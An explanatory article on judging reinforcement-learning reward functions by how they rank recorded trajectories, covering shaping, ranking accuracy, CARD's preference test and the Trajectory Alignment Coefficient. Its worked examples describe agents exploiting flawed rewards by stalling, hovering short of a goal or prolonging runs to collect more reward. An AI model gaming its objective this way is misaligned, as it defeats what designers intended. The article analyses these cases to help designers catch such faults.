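# Judging reward functions by how they rank trajectories, without running reinforcement learning

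## Two ways to judge a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer supplies the reward function, the rule that turns what happens into numbers. Training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour earns the highest numbers, even if the designer didn't intend it, so it is useful to check the reward function early. The direct way is to train an agent on it and examine how the agent behaves. Another way, which takes less computation, is to use pairs of existing recordings of behaviour where somebody knows which is better, and count how often the reward function gives the better one the higher score.

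### States, actions, returns

Take a robot arm that must open a drawer. At each moment the arm and the drawer are in some *state*: the joint angles, the position of the gripper, how far the drawer has slid out. The arm takes an *action*, a set of motor commands, and a new state follows. A *trajectory* is the record of one run, state after action after state. A *policy* is the rule by which the arm chooses its actions, nowadays usually a neural network. (For a language model a trajectory can be as short as one prompt with its response.)

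The reward function gives a number for each step, r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The *return* of a trajectory is their sum, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. Suppose the reward is 1 at the step when the drawer comes fully open and 0 at every other step, with γ = 0.99. A run that opens the drawer at step 50 has a return of 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61. One that takes until step 100 has about 0.37, and a failed run has 0.

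That reward is *sparse*. It closely matches what the designer wants, but an untrained arm moving at random will almost never open a drawer, so it gets only zeros and has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore write *dense* rewards, which also give something for progress. A plausible one gives 1 for every step on which the gripper touches the handle and 10 for opening the drawer, which ends the run. Without discounting, an arm that holds the handle for 50 steps and then opens the drawer collects 60, while one that holds the handle of a shut drawer for all 200 steps of a run collects 200. The highest total, about 210, comes from holding the handle until the last step and then opening the drawer, so this reward encourages the arm to stall.

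There is a safe way to give hints. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what is now known as *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function Φ of the state, for instance one that rises as the gripper nears the handle, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward at each step. Over a run of T steps the added terms cancel one another and leave γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first part shrinks to nothing as the run goes on, and the second depends only on where the run began, which no policy can change. The optimal policy therefore stays as it was. Apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward carries that guarantee in every environment. (In a short clip the leftover term has not yet vanished, so shaping can still change which of two clips has the higher return.)

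### Train, watch, revise

Most reward functions are designed by trial and error. The designer writes a reward function, trains a policy on it, watches what the policy does, changes the reward function and repeats. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. Language models now often write the reward functions, as in the system Eureka. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, gives an example of one round of Eureka on a simulated arm that must press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, all eight passed the checks on their code, and a policy was trained on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89% of its trials and the worst in none.

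A round like that answers the designer's question very directly, but it takes a lot of compute. A standard search in the same study trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight candidates, and on the humanoid tasks one search took roughly 24 hours on a high-end GPU. One training run per reward isn't really enough either, since results vary with the random seed. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) scored a single reward function for Lunar Lander, a small landing game, by training with five seeds, taking five late checkpoints from each, and running every checkpoint five times, for a total of 125 runs.

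A trained policy reflects both the reward function and the training, so it is an imperfect test of the reward function alone. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes the false positives and false negatives that result. A false negative occurs when the reward is right but the algorithm fails to optimise it. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual causes as brittle algorithms, badly chosen settings and chance.

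False positives are less obvious. Suppose people most want the arm to open the drawer, would next prefer that it leave the drawer alone, and least want it to pull the whole cabinet over. A reward function that swaps the last two still trains an arm that opens the drawer, and anyone who watches it will be satisfied. But if the drawer is later locked, an arm trained on that reward function may pull the cabinet over rather than leave the drawer alone. In general, watching a trained policy shows what the reward function ranks highest in that environment, but little about how it ranks everything else. Gleave and colleagues make this point with an example of three abstract states.

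The choice of learning algorithm also affects how different two rewards look. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a modest learning algorithm on its tabletop tasks because a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward.

Booth and colleagues measured how bad this dependence can get. Their test environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. After discarding obviously wrong choices of these numbers, they had 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each, ranked the reward functions by the agents' true scores, then changed one setting and ranked them again.

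Changing the discount factor (γ) or the learning rate produced an almost unrelated ranking of the reward functions. Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.04 and 0.12 for changes in the discount factor and 0.11 for the change in learning rate. One reward function scored between 5,000 and 20,000 with γ = 0.99 and between 87,000 and 102,000 with γ = 0.8. For a smaller set of 107 reward functions, the correlations between different algorithms' rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

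Some of these results are less damning than they look. The score adds up performance over the whole of training, so a reward that produces good behaviour, but slowly, ranks low. Changing the discount factor can also change which behaviour is best under a given reward, and the algorithm isn't to blame for that. Changing the learning rate doesn't change which behaviour is best, yet that result is just as weak. The environment is a toy, so the exact numbers can't be assumed to hold for robots.

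In the second half of the work, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and handed in one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this tuning of a reward to one learner *reward overfitting*. Worse, 53% of all participants handed in a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts of the grid, mainly because most participants set the numbers by how good each situation seemed, without adding them up over a run. One of them gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which makes standing at the water and drinking forever the best plan, the same mistake as in the example of the arm that keeps holding the handle.

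### Ranking runs that already exist

Nobody needs to train anything to catch that mistake. It is enough to have one recording of an arm that opens the drawer, one of an arm that clings to the handle, and a note of which is better. Such a note is a *preference label*. Given a set of labelled pairs, *ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the preferred trajectory has the higher return under the candidate reward:

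ranking accuracy = (pairs where G(preferred) > G(other)) ÷ (all pairs)

Guessing at random between two responses gets 50%. Some test sets compare one preferred response with several rejected ones and require it to outscore them all, which lowers the chance level. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), ranking accuracy is the main measure of the reward models used to train language models, largely because it requires only labels, not access to the true reward.

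Here are ten labelled pairs for the drawer, scored with the dense reward above (1 per step of contact, 10 for opening, no discounting).

| Pairs | Preferred run | Its return | Other run | Its return | Preferred run higher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Opens after 50 steps of contact | 60 | Never reaches the handle | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | Opens after 20 steps of contact | 30 | Slips off after 12 steps | 12 | Yes |
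| 1 | Slips off after 12 steps | 12 | Never reaches the handle | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | Opens after 50 steps of contact | 60 | Grips the shut drawer for 200 steps | 200 | No |
| 1 | Opens quickly, after 20 steps of contact | 30 | Opens slowly, after 80 steps | 90 | No |

The reward ranks seven of the ten pairs correctly, an accuracy of 70%. Despite this mediocre score, the reward is useless for training, because the two pairs with the 200-step grip involve the kind of stalling that training would encourage. Removing those two pairs would raise the accuracy to seven out of eight without changing the reward. A ranking test can expose only the faults that its trajectories exhibit, which is why *coverage*, the extent to which the labelled runs include the kinds of behaviour that policies of interest produce, will be important later.

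Easy pairs are the most common cause of poor coverage. During development, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tried and then dropped a check that every candidate gave an expert's runs more reward than a random policy's. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. CARD, another system for machine-written rewards, compares successful runs with failed ones instead.

Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two returns. The *Bradley-Terry model* uses it. The model gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 as

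P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(G₁) ÷ (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

so that equal returns give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the formula to learn a reward function from labels: they adjusted a neural network until its predicted probabilities fitted the choices people had made. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since human slips do not die out even when one clip is plainly better. A reward function of this learned kind is a *reward model*. The same sort of label can thus either train a reward model or test one, though an honest test needs pairs that played no part in the training.

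### Where the labels come from, and what they cost

People are the obvious source of comparisons. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors compared clips one or two seconds long and spent three to five seconds on each pair, so each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. In Muslimani and colleagues' Lunar Lander study, one author went through 148 pairs of videos. Text takes longer to judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models for language models, reports between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-labelled pair at about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers.

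A designer can collect a thousand pairs of trajectories once and reuse them to score any number of candidate rewards with very little extra work, whereas reinforcement learning requires a full training run for each candidate. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) reports building a set of 250 human-scored episodes because it was impractical to run reinforcement learning for every variant of the robotics team's reward model.

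However, people disagree with each other, which limits how closely a reward model can match their labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors labelled the same 50 comparisons and agreed on 80% for helpfulness and only 60% for summaries. A reward model that matches one person's labels 75% of the time may be nearly as good as a second person. People also can't label what they can't see, and contact force is hard to judge from a video. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot meant to scratch a patient's arm did well on its benchmark reward but at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

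Labeling runs in a simulator may require no human effort. Many simulated tasks come with a success flag, which separates successful runs from failed ones but cannot rank two successes or two failures. Researchers who have the true reward can label any pair by comparing true returns, as Christiano and colleagues did to produce synthetic labels alongside the human ones. This is useful for studying methods, but a designer who already had the true reward for a real task would have much less need for a candidate reward function.

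Language models now supply labels too. Banerjee and colleagues report a cost of one or two cents per pair, including generating the two responses. A different model, which they used as the judge in their evaluations, agreed with the human annotators 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Judging robots from video seems harder. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a small comparison in which a model's ratings of the best-performing policies were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and human ratings by about 0.23. If that holds up, language models' labels are least reliable for telling a good policy from a very good one.

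### Two questions that come apart

With γ = 0.99, the sparse reward, which is 1 for opening the drawer and 0 otherwise, ranks nine of the same ten pairs correctly. Its only miss is a tie between the arm that slipped off the handle and the arm that never reached it. Its ranking accuracy is much higher than the dense reward's, but an arm trained on it from scratch would probably learn nothing.

A reward function can be judged by whether it ranks behaviour as people want or by whether training on it gives a good policy. Some researchers care only about the ranking. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates its reward functions purely by how they rank trajectories, and states that its aim is aligned reward functions "rather than reward functions that can train policies". A designer who needs a policy that opens a drawer cares about the training result,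 and wants the ranking test in order to forecast that result with little computation.

It is not obvious how well judging a reward function without training should predict the performance of a policy trained on it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between the best reward of each round and the benchmark's own reward, using a metric that requires the true reward, and compared this distance with how well the trained policy did. The correlation was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another, so closeness to the intended reward was almost useless for predicting policy performance on those tasks. The comparison included only the best reward of each round, which narrows the range and would weaken any correlation.

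Booth and colleagues advised writing two versions of the reward function, one to specify the task and one, treated as a setting of the algorithm, to help the agent learn. Labels from people can help judge the first version. A test of the second is also a test of the learning algorithm, which recorded trajectories don't contain.

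## CARD: testing machine-written reward code on successful and failed runs

A ranking test can also be used alongside training, as in the system CARD, which uses one to choose which reward functions to train on. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how CARD's language model writes a reward function as code and then revises it without human feedback. Before training a policy on a revision, CARD applies the revised code to old runs and checks that the successful ones score higher than the failed ones, a step called *Trajectory Preference Evaluation* (TPE). The work was published in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2025, according to dblp's page for co-author Jiafei Lyu.

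### The loop

CARD has two parts, a Coder that writes and checks the code and an Evaluator that produces feedback on it. They work as follows.

1. The Coder writes a reward function for the task and repairs it if it doesn't run.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on this first version.
3. The Evaluator collects runs and uses the simulator's success flag to sort them into successes and failures.
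4. The Evaluator reports how the training went and what happened in individual runs, and the Coder revises the reward function.
5. The Evaluator scores the stored runs with the revised code. If the successes come out above the failures, a policy is trained on the revision. If they don't, the Coder receives this result as *preference feedback* and tries again, with no training in between.

Eureka, the system from the previous section that wrote eight rewards for a button-pressing arm, has no such check. With the settings in *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes 16 reward functions per round. Eureka trains a separate policy on each one that runs, then starts the next round from the best performer. Five rounds can therefore require training 80 policies, and the whole search was repeated five times for each environment in the experiments. CARD writes one reward function at a time and trains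 at most one policy on each.

### The rule

Write G for the discounted return of a run and T for its number of steps. Under Sun and colleagues' Definition 4.1, a reward function passes if

lowest G/T among the successes > highest G/T among the failures

This is the same as requiring 100% ranking accuracy on all pairs of one successful run and one failed run. Ten successes and ten failures make 100 such pairs, and the reward function fails the test if even one failed run scores too high.

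This rule is very strict and would sometimes be wrong. An arm that carries a cube almost to the target and then drops it has failed, but it did most of the task well, and a sensible dense reward might score it above an arm that fumbled for a long time and succeeded by luck. Sun and colleagues relax the rule with a threshold of 0.8, so a reward function can pass with up to a fifth of the comparisons wrong.

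The reason for dividing by T is that successful runs tend to be shorter. If a run ends when the arm completes the task, a success may last 50 steps and a failure 200. Under a reward that is positive at every step, the failure can then have the larger total merely because it lasted longer, and dividing by the length removes that advantage. (When all runs have the same length, the division makes no difference to the ranking.)

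Training doesn't remove it. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximises total reward, so an agent that can collect more by making its runs longer will learn to do so.

### What dividing by length can hide

The numbers in the following examples are invented. In the first, the reward at each step is the gripper's closeness to its goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reaching the goal ends the run. The recorded successes average 0.6 per step over 50 steps and the failures average 0.3 over 200 steps, so the reward passes TPE easily. But an agent that hovers just short of the goal, at 0.95 for 200 steps, collects a total of 190, compared with 30 for a typical success, so training on this reward encourages hovering.

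Poor coverage is part of the problem. If one of the failed runs had hovered, its average of 0.95 would have exceeded the successes' 0.6, and the strict rule would have rejected the reward. The relaxed rule might still have accepted it, because one hovering run among ten failures puts only ten of the 100 pairs in the wrong order, which leaves an accuracy of 0.9. Even without a hovering run, the totals were a warning, since the ordinary failures collected 60 each, twice as much as the successes.

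Whether the reward is bad depends on how the task ends. If a run always lasts 200 steps and the arm can stay at the goal after reaching it, the arm earns 1 per step there, which is more than the 0.95 it earns by hovering. The same code passes TPE in this version of the task, where it is a reasonable reward, and in the other version, where it is harmful.

Good coverage does not always help either. The previous section's dense reward for the drawer gave 1 for every step of contact with the handle and 10 for opening the drawer, which encouraged the arm to stall. Here are the same runs again, assuming that failed runs last 200 steps and that the arm holds the handle from the first step in runs where it opens the drawer or grips the handle throughout.

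| Run | Steps | Total reward | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens after 20 steps of contact | 20 | 30 | 1.50 |
| Opens after 50 steps of contact | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |
| Opens after 80 steps of contact | 80 | 90 | 1.13 |
| Grips the shut drawer throughout | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Slips off after 12 steps | 200 | 12 | 0.06 |
| Never reaches the handle | 200 | 0 | 0.00 |

Ranking the runs by average reward puts them in the order a designer would want, and accuracy on the ten labelled pairs rises from 70% to 100%. The reward passes even the strict version of TPE, even though the data include the stalling run and an arm trained on this reward would still earn more by stalling.

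Combining the division with discounting causes another fault. A reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does, contains no information about the task, and if success ends the run, it gives the agent a reason not to succeed. With γ = 0.99, a 50-step success has a discounted return of 39.5 and a 200-step failure has 86.6. Dividing by length gives 0.79 for the success and 0.43 for the failure, so this reward also passes the test.

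This happens because the formula discounts later rewards but divides by the full number of steps, T, which favours short runs. At these lengths, a failed run could receive 1.8 times as much reward as a successful one at every step and still rank below it. Dividing by the sum of the discount weights (1 + γ + γ² + …) instead of T would fix this, and the constant reward would then tie all runs with a score of 1. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the returns in an example in Sun and colleagues' appendix look undiscounted. Without discounting, the constant reward also ties all runs and fails the test.

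Comparing averages can also change the verdict on a reward when nothing important about the reward has changed. Suppose that successes average 0.6 over 50 steps and failures average 0.5 over 200 steps, for totals of 30 and 100. The reward passes because successes have the higher average. Now suppose that potential-based shaping, which adds hints without changing the optimal policy, lowers both totals by 10. (Without discounting, this happens if the potential Φ is 10 in the starting state and 0 in the last one.) Successes now average 20/50 = 0.40 and failures 90/200 = 0.45, so the reward fails. Any reduction of more than about 6.7 would have flipped the result. The difference between the totals is 70 both before and after shaping, so comparing totals gives the same verdict both times.

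It would be better to compare discounted totals, using the same γ as in training. On the runs given here, that test would reject the closeness reward, the drawer reward and the constant reward. It would also raise some false alarms, because a skilled success might score higher than the failures even if a clumsy one doesn't. But false alarms are less serious than false passes, since a false alarm only leads to another request to the language model, while a false pass wastes a training run.

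### What Sun and colleagues tested

The experiments cover 12 simulated robot tasks from the Meta-World and ManiSkill2 benchmarks, with five random seeds. Policies trained on CARD's rewards did better than policies trained on expert-written rewards on three tasks, and about as well on seven others. CARD used about 14,200 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), while Eureka used about 663,000.

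These results are good for CARD as a whole, but they are little evidence of what TPE contributes. Token use fell by a factor of about 47. A search at Eureka's published settings generates 80 reward functions, while two rounds of CARD generate two. That difference would account for a factor of 40 without any ranking test, and it probably also explains most of the reduction in training. With two rounds, TPE judged only one revision per task, so it had few opportunities to prevent a wasted training run.

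Sun and colleagues also ran an ablation, testing the system without preference feedback to the Coder. This comparison can help decide whether to include the feedback, but it can't establish how often TPE's verdicts are right. The language model also uses the feedback to work out what to repair, so the feedback can lead to better code even if the pass mark is set wrong.

Sun and colleagues do not report how often TPE's verdict matched the result of training, which would settle the matter. Measuring this would require training policies on the rejected reward functions as well. CARD is meant to avoid that training, so in normal use nobody finds out when TPE has rejected a good reward function.

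Definition 4.1 compares the lowest-scoring success with the highest-scoring failure, so it can't be applied when the first policy never succeeds. This is likely to happen on hard tasks, where a filter would save the most. In the appendix's example, a robot arm must lift a cube. The first training run has a success rate of 0%, yet the reward function after the second round fails TPE. A run with a few successes can still report 0%, so this result may be based on only a few successes. PROF, a later system, extends the idea of TPE to cases where nobody can run the environment.

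### A similar filter in a racing game

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, built a similar filter for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and did check its results against trained policies. They had a strong reason to want a filter, because training takes so much time and hardware. GT Sophy, the game's existing superhuman agent, takes about ten days to train on one high-end GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The search trained its intermediate agents for a fifth as long, but that is still a long time to train on a bad reward function.

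The task was to win races while obeying the rules of motorsport and showing good sportsmanship. It has no success flag, so a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, judged the trained agents instead. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions, the filter kept five, and one agent trained on each. The vision-language model then compared all ten pairs of agents and picked the better agent in each pair. Its preferences went into the data for the next round's filter.

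The filter ranks the candidates by how well they agree with the stored preferences. It measures agreement with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025). Like CARD, the filter uses the average reward per step. Ma and colleagues say they use the average because their clips vary in length and because racing resembles a task without an end. The second reason is fairly good. The arm with the drawer can earn more by postponing the end of its task, but an agent can't do that if the task never ends.

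Ma and colleagues ran the search ten times, and all ten final agents stayed within the limits on collisions and time off the track. Three of them finished higher on average than GT Sophy. A simpler version, which wrote and trained a single reward function per round, produced eight agents within the limits and one that beat GT Sophy. This version lacked both the filter and the choice among five trained agents, so the difference can't be credited to the filter alone.

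Human comments seem to have mattered more. One author watched the best agent of each round and wrote feedback on it for the language model. When a language model wrote the feedback instead, only three of the ten final agents stayed within the limits, even though the filter and the method of choosing between agents were the same.

To test the filter by itself, Ma and colleagues pooled all 400 preferences from the main experiments and drew subsets of different sizes. They scored every trained reward function on each subset, then predicted that the vision-language model would prefer whichever of two agents had the higher-scoring reward function. The predictions were comfortably better than guessing only once a subset contained around 100 preferences.

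The searches never had that many preferences. Each search collected ten per round for four rounds, so the filter had none to use in the first round and 30 in the last. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the filter "was unlikely to be very beneficial in our results".

Even the figure of 100 may be too optimistic. The subsets came from the same 400 preferences that the scores had to predict, and they included runs by the agents being evaluated. In real use, those agents don't exist yet when the filter runs. Each agent took part in four comparisons, so a random quarter of the pool includes about one comparison per agent on average, which already gives some information about how the agent turned out.

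The target labels were also noisy. Ten people who knew the game labelled some of the same pairs. The vision-language model agreed with them 74% of the time, while they agreed with each other 79% of the time. The model's agreement fell to 63% when it had only the video, without data on the car's movements. Some of the filter's apparent errors are therefore probably errors in the labels, and a simulator's success flag would be more reliable.

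CARD's ten successes and ten failures make 100 comparisons, but these involve only 20 trajectories, all from one training run on one reward function, and they may differ very little. The Gran Turismo preferences, by contrast, come from 200 separately trained agents. I expect variety of behaviour to matter more than the number of pairs for a filter that must judge reward functions nobody has trained on yet.

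### Using the labels to tune, and using short training runs

Ma and colleagues also found that most of the machine-written reward functions contained much the same information and differed mainly in how they weighted it. Each function was a weighted sum of simpler terms, such as ones for progress or collisions, and the language model chose the weights along with the code. When Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights to bring each reward as close as possible to the best machine-written one, the average correlation with it rose to nearly 1.

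If so, passing or rejecting whole reward functions makes poor use of preference labels, because the same labels could help set the weights. In *R* (Li et al., 2025), a language model writes several critic functions, small programs that compare two trajectories. The critics' votes provide the labels, and the system keeps only the trajectory segments whose labels have high confidence. It then adjusts the reward function's parameters to fit those labels, much as Christiano and colleagues fitted a neural network to human choices. Li et al. report better results than with human-designed rewards on a range of robot control tasks.

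This can also help when the first run has no successes, because a critic can rank one failed attempt above another for getting further. But the labels are then only as good as the critics, and several critics written by the same language model may share a mistake that a confident vote would not reveal.

Neither tuning nor filtering shows whether an agent can learn from a reward function. The sparse reward for the drawer passes TPE perfectly, but only CARD's next training run would show whether the arm can learn anything from it.

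*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a loop that directly tests whether a policy learns from each version of the reward function, using a short training run. If the policy's success rate reaches a set threshold, the search stops. Otherwise, the language model receives a diagnosis of how the policy failed and revises the code. Only the final version gets a full-length training run.

A short run takes far more compute than scoring stored trajectories, but it can reveal faults that TPE misses. For example, an agent that has learned to hover near the goal has a low success rate, however good its average reward per step. The sparse reward would also fail this test, because the policy's success rate would still be zero. The risk is that a reward that works slowly may look useless after a short run, or that the agent may not have had time to discover a loophole.

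Short training runs also work on tasks with no success flag. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated robots that learn to run and to hop, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses the average return over the last 100 episodes of training instead of a success rate. TPE, as Sun and colleagues defined it, can't be applied to these tasks because a robot that runs slowly has neither succeeded nor failed. Ranking its runs requires labels that grade how good each one is.

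## The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient: a graded score of agreement with human rankings

CARD's test needs a success flag and gives only a pass or a fail. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which the Gran Turismo filter used, scores how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's, on a scale from −1 to 1. The ranking can include any trajectories, even two successes or two failures. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, a 2024 workshop paper by Muslimani, Chandramouli and colleagues, proposed TAC to measure how far human-designed rewards depart from a person's preferences. Muslimani and colleagues published a longer paper on it in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2025, and a 2026 follow-up adapted the score for training reward models.

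### Counting agreements

Take every pair of trajectories that the person has compared, and check how the candidate reward orders the same two. The pair is *concordant* if the two orders agree and *discordant* if they are opposite. Write P for the number of concordant pairs, Q for the discordant ones, X for pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y for pairs that tie only in the person's ranking. Muslimani and colleagues define TAC as Kendall's tau-b on these pairs:

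TAC = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

The person need not compare every trajectory with every other, since missing pairs simply drop out of the count.

Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q) ÷ (P + Q). Ranking accuracy is P ÷ (P + Q), so in that case

TAC = 2 × ranking accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 50% gives a TAC of 0, 70% gives 0.4 and 90% gives 0.8. Ma and colleagues used this simpler version in their filter.

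The two measures differ when a reward ties some pairs. The sparse reward for the drawer ordered nine of the ten labelled pairs correctly and tied the tenth. Its TAC is 9 ÷ √(10 × 9), or 0.95, whereas counting the tie as a miss, doubling the accuracy and subtracting one gives 0.8. Tau-b penalizes ties lightly. A reward that ordered one pair of ten correctly and tied the other nine would still have a TAC of 0.32. If a reward ties every pair, the formula divides zero by zero and the TAC is undefined.

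The same reward code can also rank runs differently if the discount factor γ changes. Without discounting, the dense drawer reward (1 per step of contact, 10 for opening) has a TAC of 0.4. With γ = 0.8, and assuming that contact starts at once, even endless gripping returns only 5. Opening the drawer always returns more, so the reward ranks all ten pairs correctly and TAC rises to 1. But TAC weights every pair equally, even when the margin is tiny, as it is between opening after 50 steps (5.0001) and gripping (5.0000).

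### A car that is better left parked

The worked example in the 2025 paper is a self-driving car whose trip can end in three ways. Under the candidate reward, reaching the destination returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and crashing returns −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of reaching the destination and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, although most people would prefer to stay parked.

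| Rank | Candidate reward | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success (10) | Success |
| 2 | 90/10 gamble (4) | Parked |
| 3 | Parked (0) | 90/10 gamble |
| 4 | Crash (−50) | Crash |

The four options make six pairs. Five are concordant and one, the gamble and the parked car, is discordant, so TAC is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

The ranking includes a gamble because the same policy will finish some trips and crash on others. If the person had ranked only the three certain outcomes, this reward would have had a perfect TAC of 1. Recordings alone can't reveal the fault, because each one shows either a success or a crash, not a 10% risk. But the people in both user studies described below worked only with recordings.

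The three outcomes go back to Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, who checked reward functions from published research. Nine of these gave enough detail to work out the returns, and seven of the nine ranked a drive that crashes halfway above a car that never moves. For each reward, Knox and colleagues then calculated the *indifference point*, the success rate p at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

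G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

In the example above, p is 5/6, so the reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one of the nine was for a racing game, where that standard doesn't apply. Unlike TAC, the indifference point measures how bad the fault is.

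Rewards with the same TAC of 0.67 can have very different faults. If the return for success were −1 instead of 10, perhaps because the designer penalised fuel use too heavily, the order would become parked, success, gamble, crash, which again reverses one pair out of six. The first reward still ranks safe driving highest, so a good enough learner would end up driving safely, whereas under the second the best plan is to stay parked.

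A stronger crash penalty would correct the first reward, but it could make training harder. The reward ranks the gamble below the parked car only if a crash returns less than −90, and it rules out even a 1% risk only if a crash returns less than −990. An untrained car crashes constantly, so with penalties that large it may learn to stay parked and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The early version would have a lower TAC but would probably be better for starting training.

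### Shaping and the starting state

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so ideally it should not affect a measure of reward quality. As the last section showed, it can affect comparisons of average reward per step. The 2025 paper proves that shaping does not affect TAC if trajectories never end and both members of each compared pair start in the same way.

The proof rests on the cancellation described in the first section. In a run that never ends, only the potential of the starting state s₀ survives, so shaping turns the discounted return G into

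G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

If two trajectories begin in the same state, shaping lowers both returns by the same amount, so their order stays the same. For gambles and policies, shaping lowers the expected return by the average of Φ(s₀), so the order of two gambles or two policies also stays the same if both draw their starting state from the same distribution.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose a run that starts near the handle returns 5 and a run that starts far away returns 3. Let Φ be 4 near the handle and 0 far from it. The returns become 1 and 3, which reverses their order. The general proof also gives a high potential to the states where one of the two options is more likely to start.

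Multiplying the reward by a positive number α and adding a constant β at every step also leaves TAC unchanged, because this turns G into αG + β ÷ (1 − γ), which again preserves the order.

Neither result is exact for real recordings, because they end. After 200 steps with γ = 0.99, 13% of the last state's potential remains in the return, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two trajectories with close returns. Adding a constant to the reward at each step favours longer or shorter runs, depending on its sign.

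The theorem requires the two trajectories in each pair to share a start, which is in some tension with the need for varied trajectories. To meet this condition in their study of Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food and water in its corners, Muslimani and colleagues took every run from one layout and one starting square. But when Booth and colleagues had people write rewards for this task, the most common serious mistake was a reward whose best policy went wrong only in some layouts, which runs from a single layout may not expose. Because the condition applies only within each pair, a designer can record runs in several layouts and have people compare only those from the same layout.

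### How many trajectories are enough

In the same domain, Muslimani and colleagues tested how well a small set of trajectories can replace a large one. They ranked the trajectories by the task's true score. They then computed TAC scores for 54 reward functions, first on 1,200 trajectories and then on small random sets, 50 of each size. The table shows how closely the two sets of TAC scores agreed, measured by Kendall correlation.

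| Trajectories | Average correlation with the 1,200 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.83 means that scores from 12 trajectories order about 91% of pairs of reward functions the same way as scores from 1,200. That is encouraging for a designer who can't get hundreds of videos ranked. However, this is a toy task with error-free labels, and the 54 rewards included very good and very bad ones, which are easy to tell apart. The small sets also came from the same source as the large one, so if that source never produces some kind of bad behaviour, both will miss it.

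The 2025 paper therefore recommends choosing a varied set of runs. It used 12 runs from partly trained agents, four each with low, medium and high scores. Demonstrations by people, or by agents that imitate them, would also work.

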